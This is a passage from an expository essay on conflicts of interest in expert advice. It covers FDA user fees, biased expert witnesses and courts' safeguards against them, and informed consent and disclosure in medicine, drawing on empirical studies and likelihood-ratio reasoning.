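Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees toward the cost of FDA reviews. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, after the agency and the industry negotiate its terms. The conflict of interest is weaker than a company auditor's, because a drug company owes the fee whether or not its drug is approved and cannot choose a different agency to review it. But the negotiations give the industry influence over how the FDA works, including its deadlines.

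The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) argues for fees. In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a drug, and 70% of new medicines were approved abroad first. The median review now takes 12 months, or 8 for priority drugs, and about 70% of new medicines are approved in the United States first. The Chamber represents businesses with a stake in the fees, and it compares an average with a median. Still, money for more reviewers is a plausible reason for so large a change, and patients benefit when drugs that work are approved faster.

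The evidence on the other side concerns the deadlines that came with the fees. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, the co-editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, and colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data. If Carpenter's team is right, Congress could reduce the harm by loosening the deadlines and keeping the fees. Neither set of findings shows that fees make the FDA more willing to approve bad drugs. The Chamber itself complains that the agency too often rejects applications it eventually approves.

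The current agreement expires on September 30, 2027. Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* describes a proposed successor for fiscal years 2028 to 2032. It would add meetings between companies and the FDA, but also give priority to reviewing the protocols of major trials, which could help the agency catch a weak comparison before a trial begins. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, calls it the first deal in thirty years to cost less and involve less hiring than the one before it.

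### One trial instead of two

In February 2026 the FDA lowered its usual standard from two major trials to one, plus supporting evidence. Its commissioner and the head of its biologics centre announced the change in a journal article, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). Narayan and colleagues found that the average number of trials behind an approval had already fallen from 3.41 in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024, when 69% of new drugs won approval on a single trial.

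The agency has also lost staff. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 positions were open in November 2026, after a mass departure the year before. Makary resigned in May, and in December the government named the agency's third leader of the year, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026). The one-trial policy appears to have survived the turnover, since a December 3 trade column in Clinical Supply Leader, *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, still advised companies on it.

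Prasad and Makary accept that a second trial cuts a useless drug's chance of passing by luck from 250 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000. They argue that biology now provides other grounds for confidence, and that reviewers with one trial to read can examine its design more closely. They admit that the FDA has been criticized for letting companies test new drugs against obsolete ones, a flaw that a second trial could repeat.

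How much the second trial adds depends on how many of the drugs tested work. Suppose a working drug passes a trial 80% of the time. If half of the drugs tested work, the FDA can be 97% confident in a drug after one success and 99.9% confident after two. If only one in ten works, it can be 78% confident after one success and 99% confident after two. The policy is therefore safest where the supporting evidence is strong, but much of that evidence comes from the company. Aducanumab had one apparently successful trial and a measurable effect on the biology of the disease, and the main reason to doubt the drug was its second trial.

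## Expert witnesses in court

A court usually has no scientific staff and learns the science of a case from witnesses whom the two sides choose and pay. The FDA, by contrast, has statisticians who can redo a drug company's analysis. In the lawsuits over whether the weed killer Roundup causes cancer, the two sides' experts disagreed about rodent experiments and studies of patients. Hans (2025) notes in *Juries Judging Science* that some juries found for the users and others for the manufacturer.

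Learned Hand, who later became one of the best-known American judges, wrote in 1901 that courts call experts because jurors lack their knowledge, and then ask the same jurors which expert is right. In the passage that Hans quotes, Hand wrote that the expert is needed just because jurors "are incompetent for such a task". He pointed out that courts once had two other ways of using expertise, which were to pick jurors who knew the trade in question or to ask skilled people to advise the court. Calling experts as witnesses before a jury came much later, and Hand thought it an anomaly.

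### How a novice can choose between experts

Brewer, in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998), imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. A dozen people who know no mathematics hear from each group and settle the matter by a vote. Nobody would trust the result, yet courts do something close to this whenever scientific witnesses conflict. Brewer argues that jurors and judges who do not understand the aims and methods of science fall back on credentials, reputation and demeanor, and that a choice made this way is arbitrary. On this view, a verdict that depends on such a choice is unjustified even if it is correct.

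In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) is less pessimistic. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose between two experts, and points out many of the ways this evidence can mislead.

| Evidence | Why it could help | How an interested expert can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | An expert who answers every objection, when the opponent cannot, probably knows more | Coaching can make a witness quick and fluent |
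| Agreement from other experts | Independent experts seldom make the same mistake | Several witnesses can repeat one person's opinion |
| Credentials and ratings | Other experts have judged this person competent | A well-qualified expert can still slant an opinion |
| Interests and biases | An expert with nothing to gain has less reason to slant | An expert can conceal an interest or point to the other side's |
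| Track record | Novices can check old predictions once the truth is known | An expert can mention the successes and omit the failures |

Goldman uses the likelihood ratio to show why counting experts can mislead. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The expert's endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If a second expert is equally reliable and reaches an opinion independently, their agreement has a ratio of 4 × 4 = 16. But if the second expert endorses 90% of the claims the first endorses, whether those claims are true or false, the second endorsement has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and the combined ratio is still 4. Jurors rarely know how the witnesses formed their opinions, so they cannot tell whether a second expert adds any evidence.

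Evidence of bias is easier to get. Goldman cites a comparison of studies on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But in court both sides usually pay their experts, so knowing who paid gives jurors little reason to prefer one expert over the other.

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something others don't, and a novice can see this without learning astronomy. But jurors cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each witness has been right. Without that information, they must decide which witness seems more believable, an approach Saks (2023)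 calls more of an illusion than a solution.

Jurors do seem to pay more attention to substance than Brewer fears. Hans describes research on 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. They asked experts 257 questions, of which only 5.8% concerned credentials or experience and a third concerned causation. In an older study, judges said they would have reached the same verdict as the jury in 78% of trials, and disagreement was no more common in complex cases. This is reassuring about how juries compare with judges, but it is little evidence that their verdicts are accurate, since a judge and jury may agree because the same slanted testimony misled them both.

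### Experts who drift toward the side that hired them

In 1858 the US Supreme Court observed that opposite opinions from supposed experts "may be obtained in any amount" (*Trials & tribulations*). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) describes three kinds of expert who could produce this result. The first is a "hired gun" who says whatever the client needs. The second means to be objective but unconsciously tries to be a good team member. The third sincerely holds an unusual opinion, and a lawyer finds and hires them for it.

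*(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) reports that in real sex offender cases, opposing experts tended to score the same offender in ways that helped their own side. Lawyers might have picked experts who already leaned that way, or the experts' opinions might have drifted toward the side that hired them, which is called *adversarial allegiance*. Court records cannot easily separate these explanations.

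To test whether experts favour the side that hires them, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, hired 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the procedure. The experts first took a free course on two standard instruments for assessing offenders. Three weeks later they returned to score case files, for up to $400, in what they believed was a large legal case. A retired lawyer told half the experts that he represented the prosecution and the other half that he represented the defence. He spoke to them for about 15 minutes and left. All the experts then scored the same three main files, and only four guessed that the case was invented.

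One instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, is scored out of 40 and requires the expert to judge traits such as lack of remorse. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored each offender about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest effect in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference.

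The prosecution's expert also scored the offender more than six points above the defence's in 29% of possible pairings, whereas ordinary measurement error would produce such a gap less than 3% of the time. A score of 30 is the usual threshold for concern, so six points could easily change how a court sees an offender.

The other instrument, the Static-99, relies mostly on facts such as the offender's age and earlier convictions. Its scores moved in the same direction but by less. In 18% to 20% of pairings, the scores differed in the prosecution's favour by more than two standard errors. A more factual test therefore reduces the effect of allegiance but does not eliminate it.

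Many of the experts may not have favored the side that hired them. Murrie and colleagues conclude only that "some" experts showed allegiance, and the two groups' scores overlapped a good deal. Because each expert worked for only one side, the experiment could not show which ones were biased. Experience, specialty and attitudes toward sex offenders did not predict the differences. The experts could not identify the biased ones either. When asked who was most vulnerable to bias, experts in public employment named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones.

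The experiment shows that being hired by one side is enough to shift experts' opinions, even after only a short talk with a lawyer they had just met. Real lawyers also choose whom to hire, which can distort the evidence even if no expert is biased. Suppose honest experts' scores for one offender vary with a standard deviation of two points. A lawyer who privately consults five of them and calls the most helpful will, on average, present a score 2.3 points more helpful to their side than the typical one. If the opposing lawyer does the same, the jury will see a gap of nearly five points between two honest witnesses. The jury will not usually hear about the other eight experts, much as doctors who relied on journals did not hear about failed antidepressant trials.

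### Cross-examination and opposing experts

In 1978 a Texas jury sentenced Thomas Barefoot to death after two psychiatrists testified that he would remain dangerous. The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that such long-term predictions were wrong about two times in three. The Court upheld the sentence in 1983, trusting the adversarial process to separate reliable testimony from unreliable, and Texas executed Barefoot the following year.

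The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has spent much of three decades testing whether cross-examination exposes flawed expert evidence, and reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. Cross-examination works only if the lawyer can find the flaw. Kovera and colleagues showed lawyers an expert's study that was either sound or seriously flawed, and 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude it, whichever version they had read. Their planned questions rarely mentioned the flaws. When a well-informed lawyer asked the right questions, mock jurors noticed a missing control group, but not an unreliable psychological test or a study that failed to measure what it claimed to measure.

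Opposing experts did not help mock jurors tell good research from bad in an experiment by Lora Levett and Kovera, although such experts can recognise flaws that lawyers miss. The jurors read the transcript of a trial in which the defence's expert relied on either good or poor research. Some also read testimony from a prosecution expert, but even the version that explained what was wrong with the defence expert's methods did not improve their judgement of the research. The opposing testimony instead made jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony and more likely to convict.

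Scepticism of this kind does not make the jury's verdict more informative. Suppose jurors believe 80% of sound experts and 60% of unsound ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.33. If an opposing expert halves both rates, to 40% and 30%, the ratio is still 1.33. This helps the side that wanted the jury to ignore the science, so a party with a weak case can gain by hiring someone simply to disagree.

Other studies are more encouraging, showing that opposing experts can overcome jurors' deference to forensic science. Hans describes an experiment in which a defence expert neutralised the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by saying that the print was too poor to judge or that it excluded the defendant. In another, a defence expert who described the limits of firearms examination reduced the influence of the prosecution's examiner. But opposing experts may be able to neutralise strong evidence as well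 as weak evidence, and only a test that varies the quality of the evidence can detect this.

Whether an opposing expert helps jurors may depend on the presentation. Kovera and a colleague found that jurors judged a study better when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show its flaws and explain why each one undermined the conclusion. An opposing expert also helps when they supply a missing fact. In an asbestos trial that Hans discusses, the plaintiffs' expert testified that their lung disease was progressive. The defence called nobody to explain that the disease varies, so the jury awarded damages on the assumption that every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected.

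The economic case for using advocates depends on the judge's ability to weigh the evidence they find. These studies suggest that lay jurors can often use a plain fact from a rival expert, but have much more trouble with a dispute about methods. Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge also depends on the judge's ability to weigh what each side presents.

### Judges as gatekeepers

US judges can keep unreliable experts from testifying. From 1923 many used the *Frye* test, admitting expert testimony only if the relevant scientific community generally accepted the method behind it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess reliability themselves. They could consider whether the theory was falsifiable, whether other scientists had reviewed the research, how often the method gave wrong answers and whether scientists generally accepted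 it. Later decisions extended this duty to all expert testimony.

*Frye* let judges defer to scientists, but *Daubert* requires them to understand some science. Kovera and Bradley McAuliff tested whether they could. They asked judges whether they would admit a psychologist's study of how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour toward women at work. Some judges read about a sound version of the study, and others read about a version that had no control group, had a second difference between the groups that could explain the result, or let the researcher's expectations influence the participants. The judges were about as likely to admit the flawed research as the sound research. If they decide this way in practice, their approval is little evidence that a study is sound (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

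The legal scholar Erica Beecher-Monas (2000) argues that many judges avoid the science and apply convenient rules instead, so they exclude evidence that scientists consider uncontroversial and admit evidence with no scientific basis.

An amendment to Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since December 1, 2023, is meant to make judges stricter about expert testimony. The party that calls an expert must now show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of the expert's methods to the case. The committee that drafted the amendment was concerned that many judges had wrongly left these matters to the jury. It also warned forensic experts against claiming absolute certainty.

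The amendment should help where judges could see a problem but declined to act on it. It helps less when a judge cannot recognise a missing control group, because that judge will find flawed research reliable under either version of the rule. If judges who are poor at telling sound evidence from flawed evidence become stricter, they will also exclude sound evidence more often. This can especially harm plaintiffs, who often cannot prove what caused an injury without an expert.

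### Experts who answer to the court

Another approach is to weaken the tie between the expert and the client. Rule 706 lets US federal judges appoint their own experts, but they seldom do. When Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal trial judges for a 1993 report by the Federal Judicial Center, only about one in five had ever appointed an expert, and about half of those had done so just once. Many judges wanted to save the power for exceptional cases or were reluctant to interfere with the parties' presentation of evidence. Appointing an expert can also be difficult in practice, because a judge may discover the need for one only shortly before trial, and must then find someone neutral and decide who will pay.

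The best-known use of a court's power to appoint its own experts came in 1996, when a federal judge, Sam Pointer, chose four scientists to review the evidence in thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants. Two years later the panel reported that the evidence did not show that implants caused the immune-system and connective-tissue diseases at issue. Few single lawsuits could justify such a long and expensive review.

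Under rules in force in English civil courts since 1999, experts have a duty to help the court that overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay them, and they must state in their reports that they understand this. The declaration may deter experts from knowingly slanting their evidence, but it probably does little about unconscious bias toward the client, because most expert witnesses already believe they are objective and the client still chooses and pays them.

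The same English rules let a judge require the two sides to share a *single joint expert*. This removes allegiance to one side, much as assigning auditors centrally did in Gujarat. But Gujarat's auditors also faced back-checks, while nobody may catch a joint expert's mistakes unless one side pays for a second opinion. The expert may also share a bias common to the profession, which Goldman considers harder for a novice to detect than a financial interest. Joint experts therefore suit routine questions, such as the value of a house, better than questions on which a field is divided.

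A third arrangement keeps the rival experts but has them give evidence together. Australian courts developed this practice, often called "hot-tubbing", and English civil courts formally adopted it in 2013. The experts usually meet beforehand and write down where they agree and disagree. At the trial, the judge takes them through each disagreement in turn, and each expert can respond at once to the other's answer. An expert may hesitate to exaggerate in front of a colleague who would recognise it. The judge can also see whether one expert keeps leaving objections unanswered, which Goldman regards as a reasonable sign of who knows more. However, a confident speaker can still look better informed than a more careful one. Support for the practice comes mainly from judges and experts who have taken part and liked it, which is weak evidence that it produces more accurate decisions.

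### Measured error rates

Under all these arrangements, the court has to infer how reliable an expert is. In some forensic fields, researchers can measure reliability by testing examiners on samples whose true source is known to the researchers. The results provide a track record, which jurors normally lack.

In 2011 Bradford Ulery and colleagues published a test of the accuracy of 169 fingerprint examiners. They wrongly declared a match in about 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different people. In comparisons between prints from the same person, they wrongly ruled out a match 7.5% of the time and often reached no conclusion. They correctly identified roughly 60% of the true matches, so a declared match was several hundred times as likely when the prints came from the same person as when they came from different people. A juror can use that figure without knowing how to compare fingerprints.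 The results also contradict examiners who once told courts that their method never failed.

Measured error rates still depend on how researchers count inconclusive answers. In a 2014 study by the Ames Laboratory, 218 firearms examiners made about 2,180 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. They wrongly declared a match in 22 and called 735 inconclusive. The false match rate is 1% if inconclusive answers count as correct, 1.5% if they are excluded and 35% if they count as errors. Someone who stands to gain from a low rate will prefer the first method. Examiners in both studies also knew they were being tested, and may have been more careful than usual. A laboratory can avoid this by slipping test samples into ordinary casework, which is close to a back-check.

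Jurors may also misuse a correct number. Hans describes the "prosecutor's fallacy" of concluding that a defendant who matches a DNA profile shared by 1% of people is 99% likely to be guilty. If 1,000 other people could have left the sample, about 10 of them will match too. With no other evidence, the chance that the defendant left it is 1 in 11, or 9%. Error rates do not always persuade jurors either. In the fingerprint experiment that Hans reviews, a defence expert who told mock jurors about substantial error rates had less influence than one who simply disputed the match.

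Error rates may therefore be more useful to the judge who decides whether to admit the evidence. They are hardest to get for questions whose answers nobody ever learns, such as whether a chemical caused one person's cancer.

### An economics course for judges

Judges who cannot assess experts could be taught to do so, but a short lesson during a trial may not be enough. Kovera points out that psychology students often take semester-long courses in research methods. A longer course for judges needs a sponsor, and the sponsor may care how the judges rule.

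*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) studies the best-documented example, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges. From 1976 to 1998 the institute ran an intensive two-week course at a beachside hotel and paid the judges' expenses. Almost half of federal judges attended. The lecturers included Milton Friedman, who favoured free markets, and more liberal economists such as Paul Samuelson. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a liberal Supreme Court justice, was among the judges who praised the course. Business-friendly foundations and corporations supplied much of the money. The founder, Henry Manne, recalled asking eleven large companies for $10,000 each with a pitch that stressed antitrust law, and all eleven paid.

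Judges who chose to attend the course may have differed from those who did not, so Ash and colleagues measured how each attendee's decisions changed afterward relative to those of judges on the same court who attended in other years. Places went to whoever applied first and the course was often full, so the year a judge attended depended partly on chance. Courts also assign most cases at random, so differences in the kinds of cases judges heard should not explain the changes.

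After the course, appeals judges used more economic language in their opinions and became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against federal agencies in labour and environmental cases. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, though the increase was smaller and statistically uncertain for drug crimes. Ash and colleagues connect the drug-crime difference with lecturers such as Friedman, who wanted to legalise drugs.

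The result for agencies is less certain than the one for language. In some versions of the analysis, attendees' votes had already begun to shift before the course, which could mean that judges enrolled because their views were changing. The result also depends on how the analysis weights courts and years with different numbers of cases. The comparison group included judges who had not yet attended, so the method can measure only short-term effects.

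Even if the course caused the whole shift, it did not necessarily make the rulings worse, because judges might previously have given agencies too much benefit of the doubt. Ash and colleagues cite earlier research in which parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with economic training, which suggests that the training improved some of their decisions. But later judges did not cite attendees' opinions more often, and attendees used no more statistical language than before. They seem to have learned more about how to think about policy than how to check evidence.

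The lectures could be accurate and still serve the donors. Ash and colleagues explain the lectures' influence with the model of the prosecutor who reports honestly but chooses the investigation. Academic standards committed the lecturers to sound economics, which made them persuasive, while the organisers chose the subjects. One regular lecturer recalled that the liberal economists taught topics where they could do little to change anyone's politics. Ash and colleagues add that a course based on more recent research would be quite different, since the field now relies more on data and takes more account of how people actually behave.

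Education is a safeguard if it makes a judge's decisions depend more on the facts of each case. It is a channel of influence if it moves decisions in one direction regardless of the facts, especially if a different sponsor would have moved them the other way. We can't tell which happened from the votes against agencies, because nobody knows which agencies deserved to lose. Researchers could use Kovera's materials to test this by randomly assigning judges to a course and then showing them both sound studies and studies with known flaws. If the course improves judgment, judges who took it should admit more of the sound studies and fewer of the flawed ones, including when a sound study hurts the sponsor's side.

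## Informed consent in medicine

A patient deciding on an operation often hears from only one expert, the doctor who proposes it, whereas jurors who face conflicting science hear from both sides. The patient is the judge here, because the doctor may not go ahead if the patient refuses. But the doctor explains the illness, chooses which treatments to mention, estimates the risks and recommends an option. A surgeon may earn more by operating, or may believe in surgery after a career spent doing it.

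Consent gives patients control over their own bodies, which they are entitled to even if they choose badly. It should also filter out treatments that patients would refuse if they understood them, but it can't do this if patients agree to everything. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation to 90% of the patients who would benefit and 30% of those who would not. If every patient agrees, their consent has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 as evidence that they would benefit, the same as the surgeon's recommendation alone. If patients understood enough to refuse half of the unsuitable operations and none of the suitable ones, the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.15 = 6.

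### From permission to information

Mary Schloendorff entered New York Hospital in January 1908 with a stomach complaint, and doctors found a lump. By her account, she agreed to an examination under ether but refused an operation, and surgeons removed a tumour while she was unconscious. She developed gangrene and lost several fingers. The doctors contradicted her, but the New York Court of Appeals had to take her story as true because the trial judge had not let the jury decide. In the court's ruling, *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914), Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every mentally competent adult has the right to decide "what shall be done with his own body". Schloendorff still lost, because she had sued the hospital and the court held that the surgeons were not its employees.

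This was a right to refuse. As LSU Law explains, doctors historically had to tell patients what they were going to do, but not what could go wrong. A surgeon who got a patient to agree by leaving out the risks had still obtained consent.

In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit required doctors to tell patients more. In 1959 the neurosurgeon William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old clerk with back pain. When Canterbury's mother asked if the operation was serious, Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation". By the Canterburys' account, he did not mention the risk of paralysis, which he later put at about 1%. The day after the operation Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. He was still on crutches nine years later. Spence testified that telling patients about the risk was bad practice because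 it might deter them from surgery they needed.

Most American courts at the time asked whether doctors customarily disclosed the risk in question. The D.C. Circuit doubted that such customs existed, and warned that medical witnesses might pass off a habit of silence, or their own opinions, as a professional standard. Its main objection was that patients cannot exercise their right to decide on treatment if the profession controls what they are told. The court therefore required doctors to disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant. The older rule lets doctors, the better-informed party, set the standard for their own disclosures. Roughly half of US states still use some version of that rule.

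The new rule was still hard to enforce. To win, a patient had to have suffered the undisclosed harm and had to show that a prudent person who knew of the risk would have refused the treatment. A doctor was therefore not liable for concealing a risk that never materialised, or one that a prudent person would have accepted.

British courts deferred to medical opinion for longer. In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, who is small and diabetic, was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers have a 9–10% chance that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during a vaginal birth. Montgomery told her obstetrician more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but the obstetrician did not mention this risk. The obstetrician thought serious injury was very unlikely and that, if she raised the subject, "most women will actually say, 'I'd rather have a caesarean section'". The baby's shoulders got stuck,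 and the baby was deprived of oxygen and developed cerebral palsy. The lower courts found for the health board because other doctors considered it acceptable not to mention the risk.

The obstetrician withheld the information because she expected it to change Montgomery's decision, which is strong evidence that it mattered. She seems to have had no money at stake and sincerely believed that caesareans were against mothers' interests. Even so, Montgomery's consent reflected the obstetrician's preference instead of her own.

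In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court reversed the decision. Doctors must now take reasonable care to tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find significant, or that the doctor should know this particular patient would. They must also discuss reasonable alternatives. The court added that doctors do not meet this duty by bombarding patients with technical detail or routinely collecting signatures, so it tried to stop doctors from overwhelming patients with information as well as from withholding it.

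Doctors kept control over which treatments count as reasonable alternatives. In the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist had not mentioned anti-inflammatory drugs to a man who later died of a heart condition. The court held that she only had to discuss alternatives she considered reasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supported her view. It feared that a broader duty would confuse patients with treatments their own doctor thought unsuitable. That concern is sensible, but the ruling leaves doctors in a similar position to the prosecutor who reports honestly and chooses the investigation, because they must be frank about the options they present while their profession decides which options those are.

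### What patients understand

Legally requiring doctors to inform patients cannot ensure that patients understand what they are told. In 2009 Matthew Falagas and colleagues reviewed studies of what patients understood before giving consent. Patients showed adequate overall understanding in only 6 of 21 studies of surgery, and adequate understanding of the risks in 5 of 14. The psychologist Roy Kessels reported in 2003 that patients immediately forget 40% to 80% of what doctors tell them. Forgetting is weaker evidence of a bad decision than poor understanding is, because a patient can weigh a fact properly and then forget it.

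Some of the misunderstandings make treatment seem more useful than it is. Michael Rothberg and colleagues (2010) surveyed patients with stable heart disease who had agreed to a procedure that might include opening a narrowed artery. Of these patients, 88% believed that this would make a heart attack less likely, although trials had shown that in such patients it mainly relieves chest pain. Among people with advanced cancer surveyed by Jane Weeks and colleagues (2012), 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer did not understand that chemotherapy could not cure them. Hope probably explains part of the error, and some of these patients would have accepted treatment even if they had understood its limits. But their consent was poor evidence that they wanted what the treatment could actually do.

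A doctor can also influence patients who understand every number. McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, give the wording. Some participants read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. With radiation, all 100 survive the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. Others read the same figures as numbers of deaths, such as 10 during or soon after surgery and none during radiation.

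Only 18% of participants chose radiation over surgery when they read survival figures, compared with 44% when they read death figures. Surgery's main drawback is the immediate risk of death, which seems worse when described as 10 deaths among every 100 patients, compared with none for radiation, than as 90 survivors compared with 100. The wording affected doctors at least as much as patients.

A surgeon could therefore persuade many more patients to choose surgery without hiding or misstating anything. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor had to design an investigation to persuade a rational judge, but a doctor can persuade a patient just by rewording the results. The doctor may not intend this, since doctors respond to the wording too. The participants were only imagining cancer, so the effect on real patients could be smaller. The obvious remedy is to give patients the figures in both wordings.

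### Doctors as patients

Doctors who become patients can show how knowing less than one's doctor harms other patients. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) studied first births in California from 1996 to 2005, comparing 3,286 mothers who were doctors with other mothers from families in which at least one parent had a college degree.

Obstetricians who are paid for each procedure typically earn several hundred dollars more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth. But some California hospitals belong to a health maintenance organisation (HMO), an insurer that bears the cost of care and pays most of its doctors a salary. These hospitals and their doctors have a reason to avoid caesareans.

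| Share of first births by caesarean | Mothers who were doctors | Other mothers |
|---|---|---|
| HMO-owned hospitals | 31.0% | 26.1% |
| Other hospitals | 27.4% | 29.1% |

Johnson and Rehavi then adjusted for differences in age, health and background. Outside the HMO's hospitals, mothers who were doctors were about 2 percentage points (about 7% in relative terms) less likely than other mothers to have a caesarean. Other mothers' rate was almost 5 percentage points lower in HMO-owned hospitals than elsewhere. The type of hospital made no detectable difference to the doctors' rate.

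Outside the HMO's hospitals, the whole gap came from caesareans that obstetricians recommended after labour had begun. By then, the mothers had already shown they wanted a vaginal birth, and they could hardly seek a second opinion. In Texas, where the data included the obstetrician's identity, mothers who were doctors had fewer caesareans than the same obstetrician's other patients, though that estimate was less certain. The gap was largest, at about 4 percentage points, for mothers whose specialties were relevant to childbirth. This counts against the idea that doctors simply choose better obstetricians or receive special treatment as colleagues.

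Doctors also had fewer infections and serious tears, so they do not seem to have avoided surgery by taking greater risks. In HMO-owned hospitals, other mothers had more serious tears and haemorrhages than elsewhere, which suggests that an incentive to avoid caesareans can do harm too. The evidence is observational, and only 520 of the doctors gave birth in HMO-owned hospitals. Doctors may have differed from other mothers in unrecorded ways, but such a difference would have to explain why the gap in caesarean rates reversed in hospitals with the opposite incentive.

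Johnson and Rehavi's model helps explain how knowledge protects a patient. An uninformed patient accepts any recommendation, while an informed one refuses an unnecessary caesarean and thinks less of the obstetrician for suggesting it. Let *p* be the chance that the patient is informed and *π* the extra profit from a caesarean. In the simplest version, the obstetrician lowers the medical threshold for recommending surgery by

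*π*(1 − *p*) / 2*p*.

If *p* rises from 25% to 50%, this distortion falls by two-thirds, from 1.5*π* to 0.5*π*. A moderate chance of being found out can therefore deter much bad advice, as the back-checks did in Gujarat. But obstetricians usually know which of their patients are doctors, so those patients' knowledge does little to protect anyone else.

### When disclosure backfires

Most patients cannot acquire a doctor's knowledge, but they can learn what the doctor stands to gain. According to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah), virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) provides the best-known evidence that disclosure can do harm.

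Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in several jars. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. An adviser, who had examined the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30, suggested a figure to each guesser. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was high, and the researchers told some of the guessers about this incentive.

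| Approximate averages | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16 | $20 | $24 |
| Guess | $14 | $17 | $18 |

With disclosure, the guessers put their guesses about $6 below the advice instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by about $4, which more than offset the larger discount. Disclosure left the guessers with less money and the advisers with more. Cain and colleagues argue that advisers exaggerated partly to offset the discount they expected and partly because disclosure made them feel entitled to exaggerate. Doctors treating patients may have more scruples than volunteers giving advice about a jar of coins.

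Disclosure can also put pressure on the patient. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments showing that people could trust advice less after a disclosure yet feel more pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to help the adviser. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found that people also worried that refusing would signal distrust. Suppose a doctor invites a patient to join a drug trial and mentions a fee for each person enrolled. A patient who could have declined without giving offence before the disclosure may now seem to be accusing the doctor of being swayed by the fee.

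Loewenstein, Sah and Cain point out that patients may mistake a drug company's payments to a doctor for proof of expertise. *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust* (Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel, 2016) studied men with early prostate cancer, who can often choose between surgery and radiation. Men whose surgeons admitted that surgeons tend to favour surgery were nearly three times as likely to have it. These surgeons also recommended surgery more strongly, which may explain part of the difference.

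The pressure on patients is easier to fix than the exaggeration. Sah and colleagues found that the pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, when people could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later. A hospital could send the information by letter before the appointment and let patients give their answer to someone other than the doctor.

Disclosure may also help by changing what advisers do. Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest often rejected it if they would have to disclose it. Other experiments have found that feedback, penalties or professional norms can prevent the harm. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) doubt that the favourable results apply to medicine, because disclosure worked best when the experiment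 made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. Patients seldom suspect their doctors of lying, and a doctor biased by moral seduction is not lying. According to Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, competition for clients may even make disclosure unnecessary, but a reputation for good advice is hard to earn if patients never learn whether they needed the operation.

### Decision aids, second opinions and ethics boards

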